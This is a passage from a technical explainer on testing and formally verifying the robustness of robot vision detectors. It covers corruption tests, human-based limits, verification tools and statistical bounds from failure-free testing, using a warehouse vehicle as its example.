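One project combined the levels to check BERT 2, a robot that helps a person assemble a table by handing over the legs. The robot should let go of a leg only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. The researchers used mathematical verification, simulation and physical experiments, and when one method exposed a mistake in a model or a requirement, they corrected it for the others too. Farrell and colleagues list extending this approach beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem. For the fire-fighting drone,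 the open problems include assuring its learned perception and getting permission to operate.

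## How is robustness to rain, dirt, glare and deliberate interference measured?

A miss rate measured on stored images or a test track applies to the conditions in those images or on that track. The warehouse vehicle will also drive with a dusty lens, under a failed lamp and into low sun from the loading door. Robustness is how well the detector maintains its performance when its inputs differ from the training data in such ways. Engineers use the word for three properties, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

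### Three properties with one name

Corruption robustness is how well a model tolerates natural degradation such as rain, blur or sensor noise. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu et al., 2024) defines it as average performance over a set of image corruptions. To measure it, a tester alters many images and counts how often the model is still right.

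Local robustness is stability under tiny worst-case changes. For an image x with n values, the output must stay correct for every altered image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each i from 1 to n.

If ε is two brightness levels out of 256, most of the 6.2 million numbers in a high-definition frame can each take five values. The number of permitted images has more than four million digits, so a random sample would almost certainly miss the worst one. Engineers therefore use a program to search for harmful changes, or try to prove that none exists.

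Attack resistance is a detector's ability to keep working when someone is trying to make it fail. An attacker may be unable to adjust individual pixels but can put a large, visible pattern in front of the camera. A proof about tiny changes doesn't cover such a pattern, which alters part of the image by far more than ε. Good results in rain don't cover it either, because an attacker can design the pattern to exploit a particular detector.

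### A corruption test, step by step

Suppose the warehouse team wants to know how dirty the lens may get. A program takes the labelled verification images and adds computed dirt that covers 5% of the lens, then 10%, 15% and 20%. The team runs the detector on each version and records the recall for people within 6 metres. These results are invented:

| Share of lens covered | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
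|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

If the vehicle needs a recall of 0.95, a straight line between the third and fourth results crosses the limit at about 11.7%. The true curve may not be straight there, so the team should claim only 10%, the highest level that passed. If regular cleaning keeps the dirt below 4%, the detector has a margin of six percentage points. The team needs a similar curve for false alarms, since the detector might mistake a smear for a person. It also needs a separate recall curve for each group of people that has its own limit on misses.

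The score threshold must stay fixed throughout the test. Lowering it for dirty images would raise recall, but the vehicle will not make that adjustment in operation. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tests detectors that search for missing people from drones, sets each detector's threshold once, on clear images, and keeps it for every disturbance. The study is a preprint by two authors at a high school, who have released their code and results.

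They also describe most disturbances in physical terms. For smoke, they calculate each pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t),

where J is the colour of the scene, A is the colour of the smoke and t is the share of light from the scene that gets through. At their strongest level, the average t is about 0.25. A severity defined this way can be compared with conditions at a site. Weather services define visibility as the distance over which air lets through 5% of the light. By that definition, a stop sign 80 metres away has a t of 0.25 when visibility is about 170 metres. A car's operators can check a limit of 170 metres, but they could not check "fog level 3".

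### Why severity levels are hard to compare

Most tests still use numbered severity levels. The practice goes back to ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that applies computer-generated noise, blur, weather and other disturbances to ImageNet photographs, each at five preset strengths. Michaelis and colleagues extended it to object detection the same year, with altered versions of datasets such as COCO. These benchmarks gave researchers a common way to compare models, but the five levels are not based on any robot's surroundings.

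Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each severity level changes an image. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the altered image differs more from the original. At level 1 of the ImageNet-C disturbances, the ratio is 38.7 decibels for spatter and 13.9 for fog, so fog causes roughly 300 times as much squared error per pixel as spatter at the same level. Level 3 of the colour-saturation disturbance alters images less than level 2 does.

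Disturbances with the same name can also differ. Becker and colleagues compared the ImageNet-C version of Gaussian blur with one from research on image quality. By two of their three measures, level 3 on the image-quality scale is about as strong as level 1 on the ImageNet-C scale. A supplier's statement that a detector "tolerates blur up to level 3" therefore means little unless the supplier also names the software and gives the size of the blur.

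Measuring how much an image has changed is not enough to predict how hard detection will be. In *AegisBench*, the strongest smoke and the strongest dust leave images with almost the same contrast, but on one set of drone images a YOLOv11 detector finds 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust.

The effect of blur also depends on how large people appear in the image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scale motion blur to the size of the frame, so the same level smears a large frame across 100 pixels and a small one across 16. Most people in both sets of images have bounding boxes between 32² and 96² pixels in area, so only the 100-pixel blur is wider than most of them. A warehouse team should therefore express blur relative to a person's height in pixels at the distance where the vehicle must detect them.

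### Results for current detectors

*AegisBench* tests three detectors of different design: YOLOv11, RT-DETR and the older Faster R-CNN. On the lower-altitude set of drone images, none of them loses more than 11% of its recall in simulated rain. When the exposure falls by about 4.5 stops, to roughly a twentieth of the original light, all three find nobody in either set. Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe this as a dim dusk exposure, not darkness. Average precision, which covers all thresholds, also collapses, so the choice of threshold does not explain the result.

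The boxes that the detector still draws under these disturbances mostly stay on the right person, so it usually fails by missing people. An operator can notice a misplaced box, but an empty list of detections looks the same whether the area is empty or the detector has stopped working, and the warehouse vehicle would keep driving in either case. The percentages do not apply to that vehicle, because people look far smaller from a drone than from a forklift a few metres away.

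In a broader test, Becker and colleagues applied 59 disturbances, each at five levels, to 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. They tested YOLOv10 on the almost 1.5 million altered images, with YOLOv9, YOLO11 and RT-DETR as a check. The ImageNet-C disturbances generally reduced the score more than image-quality disturbances with the same level number. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the performance of the same four detector families declines steadily as a mixture of disturbances gets stronger.

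*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, notes that a steady average decline under its 23 disturbances does not guarantee that every image behaves the same way. The rate of decline also differs between disturbances. With blur in the distant part of the scene, the loss of performance relative to clear images grows from 18% at the lightest level to 182% at the strongest.

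Sixteen of the disturbances in the study by Becker and colleagues imitate faults in a camera or its electronics, such as a damaged focus motor or a bad cable. Some of these cause abrupt failures instead of a gradual decline. The five levels of the "sensor broken" fault alter the image by almost the same amount, so they can't be used to find a severity limit. For such a fault, it is sensible to require that the robot detect it and stop.

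The range of tested levels can also stop too low to show where a detector fails. Becker and colleagues observe that detectors may stay fairly stable up to the strongest standard level and then get much worse beyond it. If recall never drops below the required minimum, the team has shown tolerance only up to the highest level it tested. Testing at a single level provides even less information. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares many detectors at level 3, which helps a team choose between them but cannot show where any of them fails.

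### How much disturbance must the detector tolerate?

How robust the detector must be depends on when the robot is allowed to keep moving. If a light sensor stops the warehouse vehicle below 50 lux, the detector has to work down to 50 lux, with an allowance for sensor error. If nothing stops the vehicle, the detector has to work in the worst light that can occur in the building, including during a power cut. The team can therefore meet a robustness requirement by improving the detector or by restricting when the vehicle may move. A stop rule is often cheaper, but the owner will not want a vehicle that stops every evening.

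For outdoor robots, weather and maintenance records can supply the range of conditions to expect. Paterson and colleagues apply this reasoning to fog: the detector must work at every fog level expected in normal operation. They also compare the detector with a highly competent human driver.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turn the comparison with people into a measurable limit. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's decision either. They first chose eight disturbances, including frost, blur and brightness, with a checklist of ways in which light, objects and cameras can mislead a vision system. They then measured each change as

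visual change = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives. The change is 0 if people cannot notice it or if it improves the image, and 1 if all the information is lost.

About 2,000 people took part online. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant had to decide whether the image contained a car. For each disturbance, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images and their originals. Hu and colleagues sorted the results by the amount of visual change and used a statistical test to find the amount at which people began to do significantly worse. For frost, accuracy did not fall significantly until the change exceeded 0.84.

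This limit produces two requirements. The model must be correct as often on altered images as on the originals, up to the limit for accuracy. It must also give the same answer before and after an image is altered, up to a separate limit for consistency. A team can check consistency on large amounts of video because the check needs no labels.

### What the human limit adds, and what it leaves out

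The proposal's main strength is that it gives a reason for the limit, which five preset levels do not. The reason is easy to understand and does not depend on what current models achieve. ImageNet-C's preset levels go beyond what people tolerate for brightness and stop short of it for noise, blur and frost. Checking consistency also showed a weakness that accuracy did not, as one model ranked first of six for accuracy on noisy images but fifth for giving the same answer before and after the noise was added.

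None of the 13 models satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result sounds worse than it is because the pass criterion was very strict. The ResNet50 network scored 99.08% on images with added noise, compared with 99.53% on the originals. To pass, a model's drop in score plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of that drop had to be zero or less. With a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points, ResNet50 would have had to score a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on the originals, which would take it above 100%. The standard deviation came from batches of only 50 images, and larger batches would reduce it. A practical version of the requirement would also specify a small permitted drop.

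The proposal has larger gaps as evidence for a robot. Participants only had to say whether a picture contained a car, not where it was, and Hu and colleagues leave object detection to future work. A forklift driver also has longer to look than the participants' 0.2 seconds and can watch something move. The limits apply only to similar images, since the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on a collection of much smaller pictures. The accuracy requirement averages over all changes up to the limit, so correct results on many light alterations can offset failures close to it.

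Matching human eyesight also does not make the risk acceptable. A driver who sees poorly in fog slows down, so a detector that sees as well as the driver may still be inadequate if the car does not slow down too. In a dark aisle where a person might see nothing, the human limit would set no requirement for the detector, although the vehicle could still run someone over. The limit works best as a minimum. If the detector misses a colleague whom staff can plainly see in the camera image, the team needs to explain why.

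Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 7,718 participants, 14 disturbances and 16 categories of object. No model matched people across the full range from intact to completely degraded images, though a few did slightly better at particular disturbance strengths. People coped about equally well with different types of noise, but the networks' performance varied by type. A team could therefore use one human experiment for several types of noise, but would have to test the network on each.

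### Does computed rain predict real rain?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), an early large comparison, examined how models coped with computer-generated changes to images and with natural differences between sets of photographs. Robustness to the computer-generated changes was "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to the natural differences. Training on more diverse data was the only method that improved robustness to several of the natural differences. The study covered models that label whole images, and its natural differences were broader than bad weather.

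*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares computed and real disturbances more directly. It scores models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, both on images with computed disturbances at level 3 and on real images taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that they rise exactly in line with each other.

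| Computed disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that computed disturbances are a reliable proxy on average. That may be true for choosing between models, but a safety case needs stronger evidence. Squaring the correlation for fog gives 0.12, so scores in computed fog account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Computed frost predicted performance in real fog better than computed fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the ImageNet-C brightness disturbance makes pictures lighter.

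Detectors' scores in computed fog can overstate their performance in real fog even when the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. Suppose three detectors find 95%, 90% and 85% of people in computed fog, and 75%, 70% and 65% in real fog. The correlation is 1, and the best detector in the computed test is also the best in real fog. But a team that used the computed test to claim 95% recall in real fog would overstate recall by 20 percentage points.

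*AegisBench* includes a small check on real night images, in which the detection system found 2 of the 759 people in 300 drone pictures. This agrees with the collapse in simulated low light, although the pictures came from a different source, so darkness may not explain every miss. Vinaykumar and Kamasani then trained the detectors on milder simulated darkness. This raised recall by 0.06 to 0.19 at the strongest simulated level, but the improvement did not carry over to the real night images. The simulated results had correctly indicated a problem, but then wrongly suggested that training had reduced it.

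A failure in a computed test is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a pass needs to be confirmed with real images. None of these comparisons includes real dirt on a lens or a real sensor fault. The warehouse team can fill part of that gap by filming the same staged encounters through a clean lens cover and through covers with measured amounts of dirt. If the computed test predicts a recall of 0.96 at 10% coverage and the real covers give 0.91, the team should use the lower figure and correct the rest of the curve.

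### The claim a curve can support

After that check, a robustness curve can support a claim such as "At the score threshold used on the vehicle, the detector finds at least 95% of people within 6 metres when dirt covers up to 10% of the lens." Cleaning records showing that dirt stays below 4% then establish the margin below that 10% limit. Because the claim specifies the disturbance, the range and the performance, an inspector can check each of them.

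A test of dirt alone doesn't show how the robot performs with a dirty lens in a dim aisle, which may be much worse than either problem separately. Becker and colleagues restrict their main results to one disturbance at a time. If dirt and dim light can occur together, the team has to test them together.

An average score over many disturbances can hide a complete failure in one of them, so it cannot show that a model is robust to a particular disturbance. Agnihotri and colleagues also report each model's worst score over all the disturbances, which is a better warning of such failures. However, the worst score still does not give a team the margin for the particular disturbance its robot will meet.

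### Patterns designed to fool a detector

Researchers have designed printed patterns that can make a detector overlook the person carrying them, or report an object that is not there. The patterns exploit features the network has learned to rely on, and people can usually still recognise what is in the scene. How well a pattern works depends on the detector, the distance, the angle and the light, so one that works in a laboratory may not work against a moving robot.

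Shahbeigi and colleagues include malicious attacks in their list of camera degradation factors, with two states, absent and present. This is a useful reminder to consider attacks, but an attack is not a fixed condition like a scratched lens. An attacker can change the pattern used to fool the detector after developers have trained it to resist the first one, so a successful test shows only that the detector resists the patterns tested. Attacks also have no natural scale of severity, and past operation gives little basis for estimating how often they will occur.

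In a warehouse with controlled access, the safety case can rely partly on conditions at the site. Staff have little reason to hide from a vehicle that might hit them, and the owner can decide who enters and what hangs on the walls. Accidents and sabotage are still possible. A poster of a person might stop the vehicle repeatedly, and a strongly patterned jacket might accidentally hide its wearer. The team can test the clothing that staff wear and add a laser scanner, which measures distance and is largely unaffected by printed patterns.

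A delivery robot on a pavement has no such protection. Strangers can approach it, watch how it reacts and try again, and the person who gets hurt may not be the one who placed the pattern. Its makers have no means of knowing how often attacks will happen, so they cannot argue that the robot is safe because attacks are rare. They have to show that it avoids serious injury even when its camera detector fails completely. For example, they could show that it moves slowly and that a separate sensor can stop it.

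## What can be proved mathematically about a trained detector?

If a program searches for a small change that makes a detector fail and finds none, such a change may still exist. Formal verification instead proves that the model's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For an image network, the property is usually local robustness, which concerns every image whose pixel values each differ from those of one original picture by at most ε. The proof might show that the score for "person" stays above the threshold for all of these images. No computer can run the network on every one of them, so verification tools calculate with ranges of values instead.

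### Passing ranges through a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and reports a person if its score y is above 0. It calculates

d = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.2).

ReLU is a common building block of image networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. For the inputs 1.0 and 0.5, d is 0.5 and y is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the network reports a person. Now let each input vary by up to 0.1. Interval propagation finds the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

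| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| ReLU(d) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ReLU(d − 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| y | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

These bounds are sound, which means that the true score can never fall outside them. The range for y includes negative numbers, so the calculation does not prove that the network always reports a person. But the bounds are also loose. They allow a score of −0.2, which is impossible because d would have to be 0.3 in the first ReLU and 0.7 in the second at the same time.

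Because d is always above 0.2, both ReLU units are active, meaning they pass their input on unchanged. The score is therefore d − (d − 0.2) = 0.2 for every permitted input. A method that stores each quantity as a formula in d keeps the dependence of both terms on d and proves the property immediately. Plain intervals lose this dependence at each of a detector's many layers.

### Tighter bounds and separate cases

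The formulas are harder to keep when a unit could be either active or inactive. If each input can vary by 0.2, d lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and d − 0.2 lies between −0.1 and 0.7. With plain intervals, the bounds on y are now −0.6 and 0.9.

No single straight line describes the second unit over that range, but its output never rises above the line 0.875 × (d − 0.1), which joins its values at the two ends. Using that line in place of the unit gives

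y ≥ d − 0.875 × (d − 0.1) = 0.125d + 0.0875.

This is at least 0.1 for every permitted d, so the network still always reports a person. The replacement, called a linear relaxation, is sound because the line is never less than the amount the second unit subtracts.

In larger networks the relaxed bounds are often too loose, so the tool branches. For example, it treats "the second unit is inactive" and "the second unit is active" as separate cases. In the first, y equals d, which is at least 0.1, and in the second, y is 0.2. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce about a billion. Practical tools choose carefully which unit to split on and drop a case as soon as its bounds are tight enough to decide it.

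Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves the property or returns a counterexample. If the inputs in the example could vary by 0.25, it would return a case such as x₁ = x₂ = 0.75, where the score is 0. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" even when the property holds. The difference matters less in practice, because a complete verifier may also run out of time.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

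Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about a different model. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose that a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would get the answer "person". The vote then remains "person" for every image within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

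where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the image's values.

For example, suppose the values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the answer "person". Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.62. The guarantee covers a change of up to 0.62 to a single value, or changes to all 6.2 million values of a high-definition frame if each is no more than about a sixteenth of a brightness level.

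The method works on networks of any size because it only requires running them. Its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the program estimates p from a sample, whereas a complete verifier's proof involves no sampling. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network alone, so the robot would have to run the vote in operation. At SMIRK's 22 milliseconds per image, processing a thousand copies one after another would take 22 seconds. Voting works better for labels than for boxes, because box edges are numbers that differ slightly from copy to copy.

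### What the tools could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools from 11 teams and 3,618 separate problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branching on a graphics processor. These are its results on five of the 30 benchmarks:

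| Network | What may vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | Five numbers describing the aircraft's situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, which labels whole photographs | Between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A reduced YOLOv2 object detector | Every value in the image, slightly | 66 | 0 | 6 |
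| Classifiers for indoor objects (MetaRoom) | The camera's position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifiers for German traffic signs | Every value in the image | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG16 has 138 million weights, about 18 times as many as SMIRK's detector. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verification methods did not scale to the networks in many industrial applications. The VGG16 result shows that the number of weights is only part of the difficulty, which also depends on how many input values can vary, by how much, and how many units this leaves undecided.

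Branching made a large difference for the YOLOv2 detector. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear relaxations without branching, proved 8 of the 72 properties, while the winner proved 66. But the detector is far from one that a robot would use. It replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and was trained specifically to resist harmful changes. Its input images are 52 by 52 pixels and contain 8,112 values, about one 770th as many as a high-definition frame.

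Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to the worst case, as the three traffic-sign networks show. These networks restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The two most accurate ones labelled more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved any property for any of the three. The 36 counterexamples do not mean that a car would often misread signs, because each is a single image, perhaps one that no camera would ever produce.

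Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that label very small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. One network, trained for changes of up to two brightness levels, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label stayed correct under every such change for 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to eight levels, scored 57.2% and 35.5%. These figures are for a different task, but they are far below a requirement to find 95% of stop signs.

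Verifiers can themselves contain mistakes. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's makers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose faulty tools. ACT's result may be a real advance, but a safety case would need better grounds for relying on it. The organisers eventually aim to require tools to output their proofs so that others can check them.

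### Why a detector is harder than a classifier

A classifier gives one score for each label, so the property to prove is simply that the score for "person" exceeds every other score. Each comparison is a subtraction, which linear bounds handle well.

The small YOLOv2 detector outputs 845 candidate boxes, five for each of 169 regions of the image. The software usually discards boxes below the score threshold and then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which normally keeps the higher-scoring box when two overlap heavily (*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, 2025).

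Suppose two boxes around the same person score 0.81 and 0.80, and the permitted change to the image can move each score by 0.02. Suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, might then keep either one, so a proof has to cover both outcomes. Suppression can also remove a correct box when one worker stands partly behind another, because their boxes may overlap so much that the software treats them as duplicates.

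The competition avoids this problem by defining its property on the network's raw output. The detector passes if at least one box still predicts the original object with a score above the threshold. A proof of that property doesn't show that the box survives suppression, so the warehouse vehicle could still miss a person. The property also allows any number of false alarms elsewhere in the picture, which could make the vehicle stop needlessly.

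The overlap between boxes adds another difficulty. Intersection over union (IoU) divides one area by another, and each area is a product of two lengths, so linear bounds don't fit it directly. In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA address this for a network that locates the runway as an aircraft comes in to land. They first use an existing tool to calculate a range for each edge of the predicted box, then find the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have.

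A made-up example shows why the second step needs care. The correct box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the first step shows that each edge of the predicted box lies within 10 pixels of its correct position. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the parts of the formula separately:

- The shared area is at least 80 × 180 = 14,400 pixels.
- The predicted box covers at most 120 × 220 = 26,400 pixels.
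- The area that the two boxes cover together is then at most 20,000 + 26,400 − 14,400 = 32,000 pixels.

The resulting lower bound is 14,400 ÷ 32,000 = 0.45, which is below the limit of 0.5. But this calculation treats the same box as both 80 and 120 pixels wide, which is impossible. This is the same mistake as in the two-unit network, but with areas instead of d.

Cohen and colleagues use the fact that IoU rises whenever an edge moves towards its correct position, so the worst box must have every edge at one end of its range. This leaves only 16 boxes to check. Here the smallest box is the worst, with an IoU of 14,400 ÷ 20,000 = 0.72, and the property holds. The result is exact for the edge ranges, but those ranges may be wider than the detector's true output ranges.

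### What the runway proofs covered

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 40 synthetic pictures of an airport in Reykjavík, seen in clear weather from about 600 metres to 2 kilometres away. They reduced each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and required an IoU of at least 0.5. They allowed random noise, changes in brightness and changes in contrast. They report that the exact calculation outperformed plain interval arithmetic.

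The noise went up to 0.002. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, that is about half of one of the 256 brightness levels, no more than the rounding error in an ordinary digital image. On that scale, the largest brightness shift, 0.02, is about five levels, far less than the change when a cloud passes in front of the sun.

The network is also simpler than most detectors. It has three convolutional layers, which look for patterns in small patches of the image, followed by three ordinary layers, and its only output is the four coordinates of one box. It cannot indicate that no runway is visible, so the proof assumes a runway is present and concerns only its position. The proof does not cover the warehouse vehicle's most serious error, producing no box for a person, because this network always outputs a box.

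### A proof about fog

Engineers can prove a property for a disturbance that occurs on the road, instead of letting every pixel vary separately. Paterson and colleagues do this in the AMLAS stop-sign example with DeepCert, a method for image classifiers published in 2021. They chose fog because it is particularly hard for the car's sensors.

The team first writes fog as a formula with one adjustable number, the fog level ε, and then joins the formula to the network. The combined function takes a clear image and a fog level and returns the network's answer. For each image in the verification set, the tool tries to prove that no fog level below ε changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Because only the fog level varies, the permitted images form a single line through the space of possible images, which is far easier to analyse than millions of independent changes.

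Paterson and colleagues illustrate the result with a plot of mean average precision (mAP) against fog level. The mAP falls as the fog thickens, and above a fog level of 0.5 the detector violates MLR1, which requires an mAP of at least 0.90. They say that if fog in normal operation stays below 0.5, the team may argue that the detector meets the robustness requirement. The plot contains no measurements of a real detector.

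A proof covers one image, whereas the mAP in the plot summarises the whole collection and can stay above 0.90 while the detector fails on some images. A team could use proofs to describe the collection by recording the highest fog level proved for each image. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images of stop signs, the tool proves correct detection up to level 0.3 for 980 and up to level 0.5 for 940. The detector then finds at least 94% of these signs at every level up to 0.5, including levels no one has tested. That would meet a 90% recall requirement on these images but would not establish the 95% in SR1.

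DeepCert's guarantee covers the label given to a sign, but a stop-sign detector also has to find the sign. Paterson and colleagues would use a separate method to prove that small changes to the image do not cause missed detections. The safety case would have to explain how the two proofs fit together, because the second covers small changes to the image, not fog.

The fog level also needs a physical meaning, such as the share of light from the sign that reaches the camera. In real fog that share depends on distance. If a quarter of the light from a sign 80 metres away reaches the camera, half of the light from a car 40 metres away does. A formula that applies one level to the whole picture is therefore wrong for at least one of them. Real fog also scatters headlamp light and leaves droplets on the lens. The proof is exact for the formula, so any error in the formula carries over to the claim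 about the road. Robustness tests comparing computed and real fog give reason for caution.

Another way to give the inputs a meaning is to generate the images with a second network. One competition benchmark joins such a generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The inputs that vary are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The property to be proved is that the steering output stays close to the value given by a simple formula. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one. These proofs cover whole ranges of positions, but only for scenes that the generator can produce. If it never learned to produce a puddle or another aircraft on the taxiway, the proofs do not cover them.

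### From the proved property to the safety requirement

AMLAS requires more than a successful proof. According to Paterson and colleagues, the team must also justify that the property it proved represents the intent of the safety requirement in the operating environment, and that the mathematical model represents the real network and its surroundings well enough.

The small size of the neighbourhoods is one reason why this is hard. In the MetaRoom benchmark, intended for indoor robots, a typical permitted camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre. A warehouse vehicle at 1.5 metres per second covers that distance in about seven millionths of a second. Even if each proof covered that movement forwards and backwards, the team would need 50,000 proofs for a single metre of travel, with one person in one pose under one light. Pixel neighbourhoods are also too small. When the vehicle moves,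 the outline of a person shifts across the image and changes the pixels along it by many brightness levels, so the next video frame usually lies outside the neighbourhood of the last.

Proving the detector's behavior on more images still leaves gaps between those images. If none of them shows a person in a particular unusual pose, for example, the detector's behavior on that pose remains untested and unproved. The share of images with proofs doesn't give the probability of failure, because that also depends on how often the robot meets each kind of input.

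A detector can also be locally robust when its answer is wrong. If it misses a kneeling person in the original image, a proof that its output stays the same shows only that it misses the person in every altered version the proof covers. The property to be proved must therefore specify the correct output, taken from a checked label. If that label is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the detector is correct on that image.

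The proof must also apply to the network that the robot runs. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and Ladner and colleagues note that the answer in borderline cases can depend on the details of the calculation. If the robot runs a lower-precision version of the weights, the team should verify that version with a method that allows for rounding.

Finally, a property that is convenient to prove may be weaker than the one needed for safety. The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues applies the 10% limit on box size from the pedestrian-crossing example to every dimension of a detector's boxes. In the earlier example, where the correct box is 100 pixels wide, the analysis guarantees only that the predicted box is at most 120 pixels wide. The proof of an IoU above 0.5 succeeds, but it does not show that the detector meets the 10% requirement.

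The 10% requirement is easier to verify than IoU because a box's width is one edge minus the other. A team that starts from the safety requirement may therefore find a property that is both more relevant and easier to prove. Average precision can't be simplified in this way because it depends on the order of scores across a whole collection of images.

Proofs are best suited to components with a few physically meaningful inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 units each, and their properties cover ranges of situations between aircraft rather than sets of similar images. The first attempts to verify them took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of under two minutes per problem. The warehouse vehicle's decision component, which takes distances and speeds and commands the brakes, is the component most like ACAS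 Xu. The team could try to prove that it always brakes in time when the detector reports a person within a given distance. They would still have to test whether the detector reports the person. Proofs about individual images could supplement those tests, and counterexamples from the proof attempts could help the team choose what to test next.

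## How much reliability can a passed test campaign show?

To estimate how many people a robot will fail to detect in a year of work, a team has to test it in a sample of encounters and count the failures. A proof about one image and its near neighbours does not provide that estimate. If the test finds no failures, the robot may be very reliable, or the sample may have been too small to include one. A short calculation shows how high the failure rate could still be.

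### The limit after a test without failures

Suppose the warehouse vehicle fails to stop for a person with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of completing n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 encounters without a failure. If the team stages one every two minutes, the test lasts about 100 hours, which many companies could manage. The 95% refers to the test procedure, which a vehicle with a failure rate above the limit would pass less than one time in 20.

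The length of a test depends on how low a failure rate it has to demonstrate. The number of possible images does not appear in the formula. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) object that testing can probe only a fraction of the situations a trained component may meet. That is a good reason not to expect tests to find every fault, but a random sample can still measure a failure rate, just as a poll of a thousand voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

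For a rate per hour, the limit is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours therefore takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one robot running day and night. A fleet of 100 would need 3.4 years. Kurzidem and colleagues set a weaker target for their robot arm, 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would still take one robot 34 years to show.

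If a vehicle meets 20 people an hour and every failure to stop is dangerous, one dangerous failure per million hours is equivalent to one in 20 million encounters. The team would need 60 million encounters without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

A vehicle that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, a vehicle that fails in 1 in 3,000 has a third of the allowed failure rate, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000.

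### If the vehicle fails once

With one observed failure, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so p is about 4.74 ÷ n.

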